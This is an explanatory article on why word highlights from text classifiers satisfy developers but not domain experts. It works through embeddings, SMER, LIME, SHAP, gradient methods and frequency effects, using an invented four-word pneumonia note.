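# Why highlighted words in text classifiers can satisfy developers but not domain experts

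## What is a word highlight, and what do developers and experts disagree about?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. It might assign a diagnosis code to a hospital note, a clause type to a paragraph of a contract, or "positive" or "negative" to a film review. It usually gives a probability with the label, but no reason for either. A common way to supply a reason is a word highlight, which colours the words that raised the probability most.

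Highlights are read by developers, who build, train and debug classifiers, and by domain experts, who are qualified to make the decision that the classifier makes. These experts include clinicians, lawyers and medical coders, who translate patient records into standard codes. Many projects need both groups. Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, interviewed employees of a large technology company about their work on text, which included classifiers for medical documents and for statements in legal contracts. In such work the experts teach the developers the field, and the developers have to explain the model. Highlights are an obvious way to do that, but the coloured words that satisfy a developer that the model has learned something may not show a clinician any reason for the diagnosis.

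### From tokens to colours

Before a classifier processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Many classifiers then replace each token with a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Training sets these numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

fastText's *Word representations*, a tutorial for a free software library, shows how this works. The library learns 100 numbers for each word from a large sample of Wikipedia. In one of its two training methods, the program takes a sentence such as "Poets have been mysteriously silent on the subject of cheese" and tries to predict "silent" from a nearby word, say "mysteriously" or "subject". It does this across the whole sample, adjusting the numbers as it goes. Nobody gives it definitions. The numbers record the company that words keep, and whatever they capture of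 meaning comes from there.

A classifier that uses embeddings can be quite simple. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues, 2024) uses one to predict which research papers other scientists will cite heavily. It averages the embeddings of all the words in a paper's abstract and feeds the average into logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1.

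An attribution score measures how much one token raised or lowered the classifier's output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the scores for a text of n tokens as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of token i to the prediction. There are several ways to estimate these scores. The most direct is to delete a word and run the classifier again. If the probability of the label is 0.90 with the word and 0.70 without it, the word scores 0.20. Other methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding, or average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simpler model to the outputs. The simpler model's weights are the scores.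 Some classifiers don't need a separate method. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (2019) points out that a linear model's coefficients are built-in importance values.

A highlight shows these scores on the text itself. For sentiment, *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) uses the colour behind a word to show which way the word pushed the prediction, and the saturation to show how strongly. Simpler versions mark only the top few words.

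*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) gives an example that shows the appeal of highlights. A reviewer complains that Steve Martin, normally one of the funniest men alive, is not funny in this film. The classifier wrongly labels the review positive. The highlight falls on "funniest" and "hilarious", which makes the reason for the error immediately clear. "Disappointment" is among the strongest negative words, but it did not outweigh them.

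Word highlights grew out of methods for scoring inputs. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko scored inputs by leaving them out. Martens and Provost had a version for documents by 2014, and LIME followed in 2016. In 2018, Nguyen described marking the important parts of the input as the most common way to explain a single prediction, although Sun notes that research has since moved towards explanations in written sentences.

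### What developers show

A highlight is a local explanation, which covers one prediction on one text, whereas a global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour in general. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) say that the choice between them depends on the reader's job. A physician needs to know about the patient at hand, so a local explanation fits, while a scientist studying a broader pattern will usually want a global one. Developers use local explanations to examine odd cases and global ones to improve the model as a whole.

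Besides highlights, developers commonly show three things when someone asks what a text classifier has learned: word weights, co-occurrence statistics and nearest neighbours.

Word weights are the importance values that a classifier attaches to words across all texts. *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a linear classifier to sort old internet discussion posts into four topics. It multiplies each word's coefficient by the word's average value in the training texts and prints the top five words per topic. The list for space includes "nasa", "orbit" and "moon", which is reassuring. The list for atheism is "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". "Caltech" comes from email addresses left in the posts, and "keith" probably does too, since a post printed in the tutorial quotes somebody called Keith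 with a Caltech address. "Caltech" is a spurious cue, a word that predicts the label in the available data but is no evidence for it. The list is useful to a developer, who can see from it that the addresses need to be removed and the classifier retrained.

Co-occurrence statistics show which words turn up together, or which words turn up with which label, more often than chance would give. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information:

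PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Suppose a word occurs in 20 per cent of texts and 10 per cent of texts carry a certain label. If the word and the label were unrelated, they would be expected to occur together in 2 per cent of texts. The ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence would then be 1, and the PMI, which is the logarithm of that ratio, would be 0. If they occur together in 6 per cent of texts, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is positive. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes a table of the top words for each label by this measure. *Introducing the Data Measurements Tool* (Hugging Face, 2021) presents software that displays a version of it for pairs of words in a dataset, mainly so that developers can look for stereotypes.

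Nearest neighbours are the words whose embeddings lie closest to that of a given word. The fastText documentation recommends looking at them as a simple check on an embedding's quality. For "asparagus", the library returns "beetroot", "tomato" and "horseradish", each with a similarity of about 0.81, where 1 is the similarity of a word to itself. The same check works outside language. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, 2016) gives the example of an engineer checking that an embedding of songs places "Whole Lotta Love" near "Stairway to Heaven" and not near "Let It Go".

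All of this is useful to someone building a classifier, but most of it doesn't describe how the classifier decides. PMI describes the dataset, and one can compute it without training a classifier. Nearest neighbours describe the embedding, which may have been trained on Wikipedia before the labels were chosen. The word weights do describe how the classifier decides, but only for texts in general. For an expert reading a single document, only the highlight gives information about that document.

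### A four-word note

Take an invented case, much shorter than any real record. A classifier reads the note "consolidation ward ward the" and labels it pneumonia. "Consolidation" is a radiological finding: part of the lung that should hold air shows up on the image as filled with something else, often fluid. "Ward" is a place in a hospital, and in this invented setting it merely tends to appear in notes about pneumonia. The highlight marks "ward" most strongly. With bold type for the strongest colour, it looks like this:

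> consolidation **ward** **ward** the

From the colours, a developer can immediately see that the classifier learned from its training notes to associate "ward" with the label, and that this association affected the prediction. The developer can then delete "ward" and run the note again, or count how often the word occurs under other labels. They may find that the pneumonia notes came mostly from inpatients and the rest from outpatient clinics. That would tell them something about the data, much as "caltech" revealed the stray email addresses.

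A clinician would ask what a ward has to do with pneumonia, since patients are on wards for many other reasons, such as broken hips. If the same patient had stayed at home, the note would not contain the word "ward", but the lungs would be the same. The clinician would also want to know whether the classifier used the consolidation, which suggests pneumonia but can have other causes. The clinician would then have questions that highlighting these four words could not answer, such as whether the patient had a fever or a cough.

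### Two questions, one display

The developer and the clinician both read the highlight correctly, but they have different questions. The developer wants to know what the model used, which can be settled by experimenting on the program, without any knowledge of lungs. The clinician wants to know whether what the model used is a good reason for the label. That is a question about pneumonia, so answering it takes a medical test of what counts as a valid reason, one that goes beyond the program. Problems arise when people treat a single highlight as the answer to both questions.

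Researchers have a term for each side of this disagreement: faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model used, and plausibility is how well it agrees with the reasons a person would accept. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this is dangerous because an explanation can have either property without the other. Plausibility is slightly weaker than what the clinician wants, since people sometimes accept bad reasons.

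If the classifier really did rely on "ward", the highlight above is faithful but implausible. A different scoring method might have highlighted "consolidation" most strongly, and the clinician would have accepted that and formed a false belief about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that such a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination of all. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

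They also invent a highlighting system to show that highlights can be useful without being faithful. The system colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the colours have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers.

Developers face the problem as well. The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a debugging tool, highlights words in a message about kidney stones that a classifier has assigned to medicine. It says the highlighted words make sense but might be "just a nice-looking lie". To check, it deletes six words, including "kidney", "stones" and "medication". The probability of medicine falls from 0.995 to 0.376, so those words did affect the classifier's prediction. The tutorial then builds a deliberately silly classifier that chooses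 medicine if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The highlight shows "medication" but not the odd-number rule, because the length of the text is not a property of any single word.

Even a faithful highlight leaves the user to work out why the system reached its decision. *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (2023) therefore describes saliency maps, another name for highlights, as incomplete explanations. Calderon and Reichart likewise reserve the word "explanation" for insights communicated to an audience in terms it understands, which a row of scores does not do by itself. The developer of the pneumonia classifier can work out the reason from the coefficients, word counts and lists of neighbours, but the clinician sees only four words, two of them brightly coloured, and cannot tell from medical knowledge why "ward" should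 count.

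## How does a classifier built on word embeddings give each word a score?

The score of "ward" in the four-word note comes from two rounds of training. In the first, a program learns embeddings from a large collection of unlabelled text. In the second, another program uses notes that people have labelled to learn how much weight to give each number in the embeddings. Neither program uses any medical information beyond the patterns in these texts. For a simple classifier, a reader can trace the arithmetic from those patterns to the colour on the word.

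### Embeddings from co-occurrence

fastText's exercise of predicting "silent" from a nearby word is an example of skip-gram, a training method that the program word2vec made popular in 2013. Picking the right word out of a huge vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so word2vec uses an easier task called negative sampling. For every real pair of nearby words in the text, such as "consolidation" and "lung", it makes k false pairs by combining "consolidation" with words drawn at random. It then learns to tell real pairs from false ones.

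The program keeps two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each word. The word vector becomes the embedding, and the context vector represents the word when it appears as another word's neighbour. For each pair, the program computes the dot product of one word's word vector and the other's context vector by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Training adjusts the vectors so that real pairs get high dot products and false pairs get low ones.

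Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the value that each dot product reaches if this training succeeds completely:

word · context = PMI(word, context) − log k

PMI is the same measure as before, applied to two words instead of a word and a label. An example with invented numbers shows why the formula holds. Suppose a collection contains a million pairs of nearby words. "Consolidation" is the first word in 1,000 of them and "lung" is the second word in 2,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would form about 2 pairs, but they form 40. With k = 5, the program also creates five random pairs for each of the 1,000 real pairs that start with "consolidation", and about 10 of those 5,000 random pairs will have "lung" as the second word. So 40 of the 50 pairs are real, which makes the odds 4 to 1. The dot product settles at the logarithm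 of those odds, 1.39. The formula gives the same answer, because the PMI is log 20, or 3.00, and subtracting log 5, or 1.61, leaves 1.39.

Training implicitly factorises a large table with a row for every word, a column for every context and PMI − log k in each cell. This means it finds vectors whose dot products reproduce the table, without ever building the table. Two words with similar rows should then get similar vectors, even if they never appear side by side. Levy and Goldberg call this an intuition and say they know of no formal proof.

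The formula is exact only if each word's vector has enough numbers to reproduce every cell. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that this never happens in practice. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words. With k = 5, training ended 39 per cent away from the optimum when each word had 100 numbers, and 7 per cent away when each had 1,000.

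A real embedding is therefore a compressed version of the table. Levy and Goldberg show that the compression favours accuracy on frequent pairs. Karkada and colleagues solved a slightly simplified version of word2vec exactly and found that it learns the patterns in the table one at a time, strongest first, until it has used all the vectors' dimensions. When the model is trained on Wikipedia, each of the strongest patterns corresponds to a recognisable topic. "Consolidation" and "ward" can easily be close together in such an embedding because both relate to hospitals.

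Co-occurrence matters in newer systems too. In both word embeddings and large language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often two months appear together in ordinary text, which depends on how far apart they are in the year. The circle persisted when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. This suggests that a developer could not reliably remove an unwanted association between two words just by deleting the sentences that contain both.

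### From word vectors to a probability

Dvořáčková and colleagues built a citation classifier that averages the word embeddings in a text and applies logistic regression to the average. This model is simple enough to show exactly what each word adds. Their method, SMER (Self-model Rated Entities), scores each word by running the trained classifier on it as if it were a whole document.

Let a document have N words with embeddings v₁, …, v_N. Logistic regression has a list of weights β and an intercept b, which is a constant that it adds to every text. The document's logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, is

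λ(document) = b + β · (v₁ + … + v_N) / N

and the probability of the label is 1 / (1 + e^(−λ)). For a document of one word, the logit is simply λ(w) = b + β · v. Since the average of N copies of b is still b, one can move the intercept and the weights inside the average:

λ(document) = [ (b + β · v₁) + … + (b + β · v_N) ] / N = [ λ(w₁) + … + λ(w_N) ] / N

The document's logit is the mean of its words' logits. This derivation is exact and needs no second model or random sampling.

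Suppose each word in the note "consolidation ward ward the" has an embedding of only two numbers, and the classifier has weights (3, −1) and an intercept of −0.5.

| Word | Embedding | Calculation | Word logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| consolidation | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.7 − 0.1 − 0.5 | 2.1 |
| ward | (0.8, 0.2) | 2.4 − 0.2 − 0.5 | 1.7 |
| the | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.5 | −0.3 |

The document's logit is (2.1 + 1.7 + 1.7 − 0.3) / 4 = 1.3, which gives a probability of 0.79 for pneumonia. Each word contributes a quarter of its logit. "Consolidation" contributes 0.525 and each "ward" contributes 0.425, so the two together contribute 0.85. For the same classifier and note, software that adds up repeated words will colour "ward" most strongly, as in the highlight above, while software that scores each occurrence separately will colour "consolidation" most strongly.

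The decomposition holds for logits but not for probabilities. As one-word documents, the three words get probabilities of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.43, and averaging these over the four positions gives 0.75 instead of 0.79. The words rank in the same order on both scales.

This account is complete enough for a developer, but a clinician can still ask why "ward" has a logit of 1.7. The logit is high mainly because the first number in the word's embedding is 0.8, which the classifier multiplies by 3. That first number has no name or medical meaning. It is high for "ward" because of the words around "ward" in the unlabelled text, and its weight is 3 because labelled pneumonia notes tended to have high averages in that position.

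### Words that never had a label

The classifier learns one weight for each position in the embedding, not one for each word, so it can score any word that has an embedding, even one that never occurred in a labelled note. Suppose "infiltrate", another radiology term, is missing from the labelled notes but common in the unlabelled text, where the words around it give it the embedding (0.85, 0.15). Its logit is 2.55 − 0.15 − 0.5 = 1.9. A bag-of-words classifier learns a separate weight for each word in the labelled notes, so it would have to ignore "infiltrate".

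Spurious cues spread in the same way. If "bedside" has the embedding (0.75, 0.2) because it appears in similar contexts to "ward", its logit is 1.55, and it will count towards pneumonia even though no labelled example linked the two. The logits of any two words can differ by at most the length of the weight list times the distance between their embeddings. The length here is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, so the logits of two words 0.1 apart can differ by no more than 0.32.

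Dvořáčková and colleagues trained their embeddings on abstracts from 2019 to 2022, but their classifier's labelled examples came only from 2019 and 2020. The name of the antiviral drug nirmatrelvir first appeared in the collection in 2022. The classifier still gave it a score of 0.99 for high citation impact, because the name's embedding lies among those of other COVID-19 drugs.

### Tests on coronavirus papers

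The team tested SMER on abstracts from CORD-19, a large collection of papers related to the coronavirus. A paper counted as highly cited if its citations in a given year exceeded the median. In the most recent evaluation, the team trained on papers from 2019 and 2020 and tested on other papers from 2020, using citations from 2021. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random highly cited paper above a random little-cited one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The embedding classifier scored 0.77 and a bag-of-words classifier 0.73. Both figures cover only the most cited 5 per cent and the least cited 5 per cent of the test papers, so they are weak evidence about performance on the papers in between.

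In an earlier evaluation, the embedding classifier trained on papers from 2018 and 2019 scored only 0.47 on papers from 2020, probably because the pandemic had changed what scientists cited. SMER's decomposition would be just as exact for that classifier, since its accuracy as an explanation does not depend on how well the classifier performs.

To compare SMER with other methods, the researchers ranked words by their importance across the whole collection. They then deleted the top ten words one by one from the test abstracts and plotted how much the predicted probability changed. A larger area under this curve means the method found words the classifier depended on more.

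| Method | Area under the removal curve |
|---|---|
| SMER | 0.50 |
| LIME, averaged over texts | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.33 |
| Decision tree imitating the classifier | 0.27 |
| LIME, combined by another method | 0.26 |
| Random words | 0 |

SMER's lead over averaged LIME is much smaller than the gap between the two ways of combining LIME scores. The SHAP figure also needs care because the team ranked words by the absolute size of their SHAP scores. Words that lower the probability could therefore rank highly, and deleting them would raise it. SMER's derivation is a stronger argument for it than this comparison. SMER also did better than LIME on a set of film reviews.

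The researchers also tested whether high-scoring words were associated with success. For each word, they calculated the share of papers containing it that later became highly cited. SMER scores correlated with this share more strongly than bag-of-words weights did. But the share measures how often a word occurs with a label, so a spurious cue could do as well on this test as a word that reflects a good reason.

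Co-author Marcin Joachimiak, a bioscientist, helped interpret the highest-scoring words. Among words new since 2021, the top scorers included "omicron" (0.998), the antibody drug casirivimab (0.996) and the vaccine Covaxin (0.958). The team then looked at high-scoring words whose embeddings were close to a chosen drug. Near imdevimab, an antibody drug, every word was another antibody drug, a synonym or combination of such drugs, or the general term "monoclonal". Near the antiviral remdesivir, 13 of the top 14 words were small-molecule drugs for COVID-19. Eleven of the 14 had appeared in the literature before 2020, which the team took as a sign that the method can identify repurposed drugs.

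Joachimiak confirmed that the words are biologically relevant, but that doesn't explain why a paper that mentions them should attract citations. The groups are also tidy largely because the researchers first selected words close to the chosen drug in the embedding and only then sorted them by score. The scores differ even among three names that a biologist would take to mean the same product. "Moderna" gets 0.95 and "mrna-1273", the code name of Moderna's vaccine, gets 0.97, which the team cites as evidence of consistency. But "Spikevax", the vaccine's brand name, gets 0.64. The team attributes the lower score to the word's rarity, since it occurs in only 41 papers.

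### Scores for classifiers without an exact decomposition

SMER works because the classifier averages embeddings and then applies a linear formula. Neural networks with several layers combine words in more complicated ways, so the logit of a text is not the mean of the logits of its words. For these classifiers, developers use methods that estimate each word's influence.

Deletion is the simplest of them, and even on the four-word note it gives different results from SMER. Deleting "consolidation" lowers the logit from 1.3 to 1.03, while deleting "the" raises it to 1.83 and the probability from 0.79 to 0.86. By this measure "the" has the largest effect of any word in the note, because removing it leaves an average of only hospital words. In general, deleting a word from this classifier lowers the logit by (λ(word) − λ(document)) / (N − 1), so the direction of the change depends on whether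 the word's score is above or below the document's average.

LIME deletes many words at once to make each shortened copy of the text. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, it records only which distinct words each copy contains, so it removes or keeps both occurrences of "ward" together. It then fits a simpler, linear model with a limited number of words to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

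Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. LIME correctly identified an association that the classifier used. However, LIME cannot describe behaviour that has nothing to do with the presence of words, such as the odd-number rule in eli5's silly classifier, and it can mislead if the classifier is far from linear even for similar texts. Because the copies are random, the scores can also vary from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues expected their weighting to make LIME fairly robust to this, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists instability across repeated runs as a known weakness.

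SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For a text with M words, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every subset of the other words, |S| is the number of words in it and f is the classifier's output. This amounts to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that each word makes.

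Suppose a film-review classifier gives an empty text a 0.5 probability of being positive, "not" 0.4, "good" 0.9 and "not good" 0.2. Adding "not" first changes the probability by −0.1, and then adding "good" changes it by −0.2. Adding "good" first changes it by +0.4, and then adding "not" changes it by −0.7. Averaged over the two orders, "not" scores −0.4 and "good" scores +0.1. These scores add up to −0.3, the difference between the empty text and the full one. Simple deletion would give "good" a negative score, since removing it from "not good" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4.

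Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the output meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent words score zero, and a word's score does not fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes more. A text of 20 distinct words has more than a million subsets, so Kernel SHAP, their practical version, estimates the scores with the same kind of regression as LIME, but with different weights. LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all the words, whereas Kernel SHAP also gives high weight to copies that keep almost none.

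SHAP also needs a rule for treating a word as absent, since most classifiers cannot process a missing input. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output when the word is unknown. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's score is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. A word's score can therefore change if the developer chooses a different set of texts for comparison.

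Gradient methods need access to the inside of the classifier. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one number in an embedding changes. Multiplying each number in a word's embedding by its gradient and adding the results gives a score for the word. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though an input of 0 would give an output of 0.

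Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, which for text can be an embedding of all zeros. It averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the real embedding, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two embeddings. In the example, this correctly gives the input a score of 1. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In practice, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

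Integrated gradients and SHAP can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because that input sets the output at every step between the baseline and the actual values. SHAP's formula gives each input half the credit. The researchers admit that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

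Even the pneumonia classifier, with its exact decomposition, gives three different sets of scores:

| Word | Share of the logit (SMER) | Fall in the logit after deletion | Embedding times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| consolidation | 0.525 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| ward (both) | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| the | −0.075 | −0.53 | 0.05 |

All of these numbers are correct. SMER divides the intercept of −0.5 equally among the four words, which makes the score of "the" negative. The gradient calculation leaves the intercept out, so "the" gets a slightly positive score. Because this classifier's logit is linear, integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give the same values as the last column, and so would SHAP's formula if it replaced absent words with zeros. If a clinician sees "the" coloured as evidence against pneumonia, the colour may reflect only the choice to divide the intercept among the words.

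### Attention and words in context

Some classifiers use attention, a component of many neural networks that assigns a weight to each position in the text and uses the weights to combine the vectors at those positions. The weights look like ready-made word scores, and developers often display them as a highlight. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, warn that this can mislead, because the vector at a position may no longer represent only the word there. In their example, the vector at "movie" might be 80 per cent "movie" and 20 per cent "the" and "good", so a high weight there doesn't mean that "movie" alone was important.

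The mixing happens because these networks use contextual embeddings, which depend on the rest of the text. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes the text through a stack of blocks. Each block replaces the vector at every position with one built from a weighted combination of the vectors at all positions. After a single block, each vector depends on the entire input (Hou and Castanon, 2023, *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*).

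Suppose that, in the pneumonia note, one step of mixing makes the vector at the first "ward" 70 per cent "ward" and 30 per cent "consolidation". The new vector is (0.83, 0.17), and with the same weights as before its logit is 1.82, of which 1.19 comes from "ward" and 0.63 from "consolidation". A highlight based on this vector would colour "ward". The clinician would object to that, although about a third of the score came from a radiological finding they would accept as evidence. The blocks in a real transformer also apply non-linear steps, which make the two parts harder to separate.

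Researchers have also asked whether a network could make the same prediction with very different attention weights. If it could, the weights would be a doubtful explanation of that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that such alternatives exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed. They also found that how well attention explains a prediction depends on the task and dataset, and they advise developers to test it for each case.

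Calculating gradients for the input embeddings, where each vector still belongs to one token, avoids part of the problem. Hou and Castanon argue that the resulting scores are often confusing because they mix information that matters for the label with general information about language. Their method calculates scores at a later layer and uses the part of the model that predicts missing words to estimate how much each original token contributes to each vector there. In their tests, deleting the tokens this method picked out hurt the classifier's performance more than deleting the tokens rival methods picked out.

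Dvořáčková and colleagues consider two ways to extend SMER to contextual embeddings. The first is to average all the vectors a word receives across the training texts and build the classifier on those averages. The decomposition remains exact, but "ward" again has the same vector in every note. The second is to keep the contextual vectors in the classifier and score each word by processing it alone. The team has no proof that the decomposition holds in this case, since the vector for "ward" on its own may differ from the one the classifier used in the note.

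## Why do frequent and co-occurring words score high?

A word such as "ward" can score high for several unrelated reasons. It may occur many times in the note. It may be so common in the training notes that the classifier picks up even a slight association with the label. It may indicate which hospital the note came from, or it may help the classifier interpret another word. The highlight looks the same in each case, but a developer would need a different fix for each.

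### Repetition

The pneumonia classifier averages embeddings, so each occurrence of a word adds the word's logit divided by the length of the note. In a note of 100 words, a common word with a logit of 0.3 that occurs ten times adds 0.03, which is more than the 0.021 added by a single "consolidation" with its logit of 2.1.

Classifiers that count words directly often correct for this with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the text by a measure of how rare the word is in the whole collection. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, use this version:

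φⱼ = mⱼvⱼ / √(m₁²v₁² + … + m_d²v_d²), with vⱼ = log[(D + 1) / (Dⱼ + 1)] + 1

Here mⱼ is the number of times word j occurs in the text, d is the number of distinct words in the text, D is the number of documents in the collection, and Dⱼ is the number that contain word j.

They then worked out what LIME returns for a linear classifier, which multiplies each φⱼ by a coefficient cⱼ and adds up the results. LIME's weight for word j is approximately

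1.36 × cⱼ × φⱼ

The factor 1.36 is the same for every word, so a word's score, which covers all its occurrences together, is high if its coefficient is large, if it occurs often in the text, or both. The formula does not cover neural networks, and its derivation assumes that LIME makes a very large number of shortened copies of the text, that it weights them equally, and that no single word dominates the text. LIME's default settings don't weight the copies equally, but the results of 100 runs on a text of 29 distinct words were still close to the formula.

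The four-word note is too short for the factor of 1.36, but it shows how φ behaves. If "the" appears in all 999 notes of a collection, "ward" in 99 and "consolidation" in 9, their v values are 1, 3.30 and 5.61.

| Note | φ of "consolidation" | φ of "ward" | φ of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| consolidation ward the | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| consolidation ward ward the | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

If the classifier gives "ward" and "consolidation" the same coefficient, a second occurrence of "ward" is enough to rank it first, even though "ward" is eleven times as common as "consolidation" in the collection. The score of "consolidation" falls, even though the finding it describes has not changed.

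TF-IDF therefore reduces the effect of common words without removing it. In this version v never falls below 1, so ten occurrences of "the" still count for more than one "consolidation" if their coefficients are equal. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (Horn, Arras et al., 2017) leaves out the "+ 1", so a word that occurs in every document gets a value of zero. The classifier that averages embeddings does not correct for common words.

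### Slight associations in common words

Suppose half the training notes have the pneumonia label. One word occurs in 10,000 notes, and 52 per cent of those have the label. Another occurs in 50 notes, and 62 per cent of those do. The rarer word looks like the better clue, but 62 per cent of 50 is 31 notes, only six more than half, which could easily be luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take this into account with a z-statistic:

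z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of texts with the word, p̂ is the share of those texts that have the label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word and the label were unrelated. The common word has a z of 4.0 and the rare word has a z of 1.7. A word unrelated to the label would reach a z of 4.0 by chance about 3 times in 100,000, and a z of 1.7 about 4 times in 100.

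Training a classifier favours common words much as z does, although the classifier does not calculate z. Training usually maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all the training texts, of the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Taken alone, a word can raise this total by about z²/2, which is 8.0 for the common word and 1.4 for the rare one. Most training procedures also penalise large weights, and the common word needs a weight of only log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08, while the rare word needs log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. The classifier will therefore tend to learn the common word's slight association in full and underestimate the rare word's stronger one. If the classifier counts every occurrence, repetition adds to the effect, since ten occurrences at 0.08 each total 0.8, which is more than a single occurrence at 0.49.

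Gardner and colleagues looked for such words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" according to whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to". For "entailment", "there" came first and "near" fifth. Nobody would offer these words as a reason for either label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by PMI, which tends to miss these words. When all labels are equally common, PMI ranks words by p̂ regardless of n, so a word that occurs once can top the list unless the developer sets a minimum count.

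Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up these associations by giving a trained model single words instead of whole sentences. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The team admits that single words are very unnatural inputs, so a model may treat them differently in a sentence.

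More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. In the team's model of dataset collection, people discard a fraction r of the texts that contain a certain word and have one of the two labels. The other label's share of the remaining texts with that word is then 1 / (2 − r), so discarding 8 per cent raises it from 50 to 52 per cent. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves that share at 52 per cent but increases n, and z grows with the square root of n.

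Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding no single word should predict the label, since even "amazing" can occur in a bad review. They concede that it makes sense for a system built only to classify reviews to use "amazing". The assumption fits medical notes even less well, because "consolidation" alone is a good clue to pneumonia. For such tasks, a high z shows that an association is probably real in the data, but not whether it is a good reason for the label.

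### Differences and ratios

Frequency also distorts the lists that developers compile to see which words are typical of a label. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared the words that Democrats and Republicans used in US Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, "to" headed the Democratic list and "the" headed the Republican one. When they divided the rates instead, Republicans were 5.4 times as likely as Democrats to use "baby", which makes sense, but 7.4 times as likely to use "April". Words that only one party used had infinite ratios.

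Ranking words by the difference in their frequency between two groups and ranking them by the ratio both go wrong because of chance variation. A word that makes up 6 per cent of all speech can easily differ between the groups by a few tenths of a percentage point, which is more than the total use of most words. Ratios can instead rank rare words too high, because a word that occurs once in one group needs only a few occurrences in the other to reach a ratio of 7.

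Developers often respond by deleting a fixed list of function words or by setting a minimum count. Monroe and colleagues object to both. Deleting function words would remove "her", which clearly matters in a debate about abortion, and would leave in "Senate", which ranks high only because senators say it so often. A minimum count of 10 tends to produce a list of words that occur just over 10 times.

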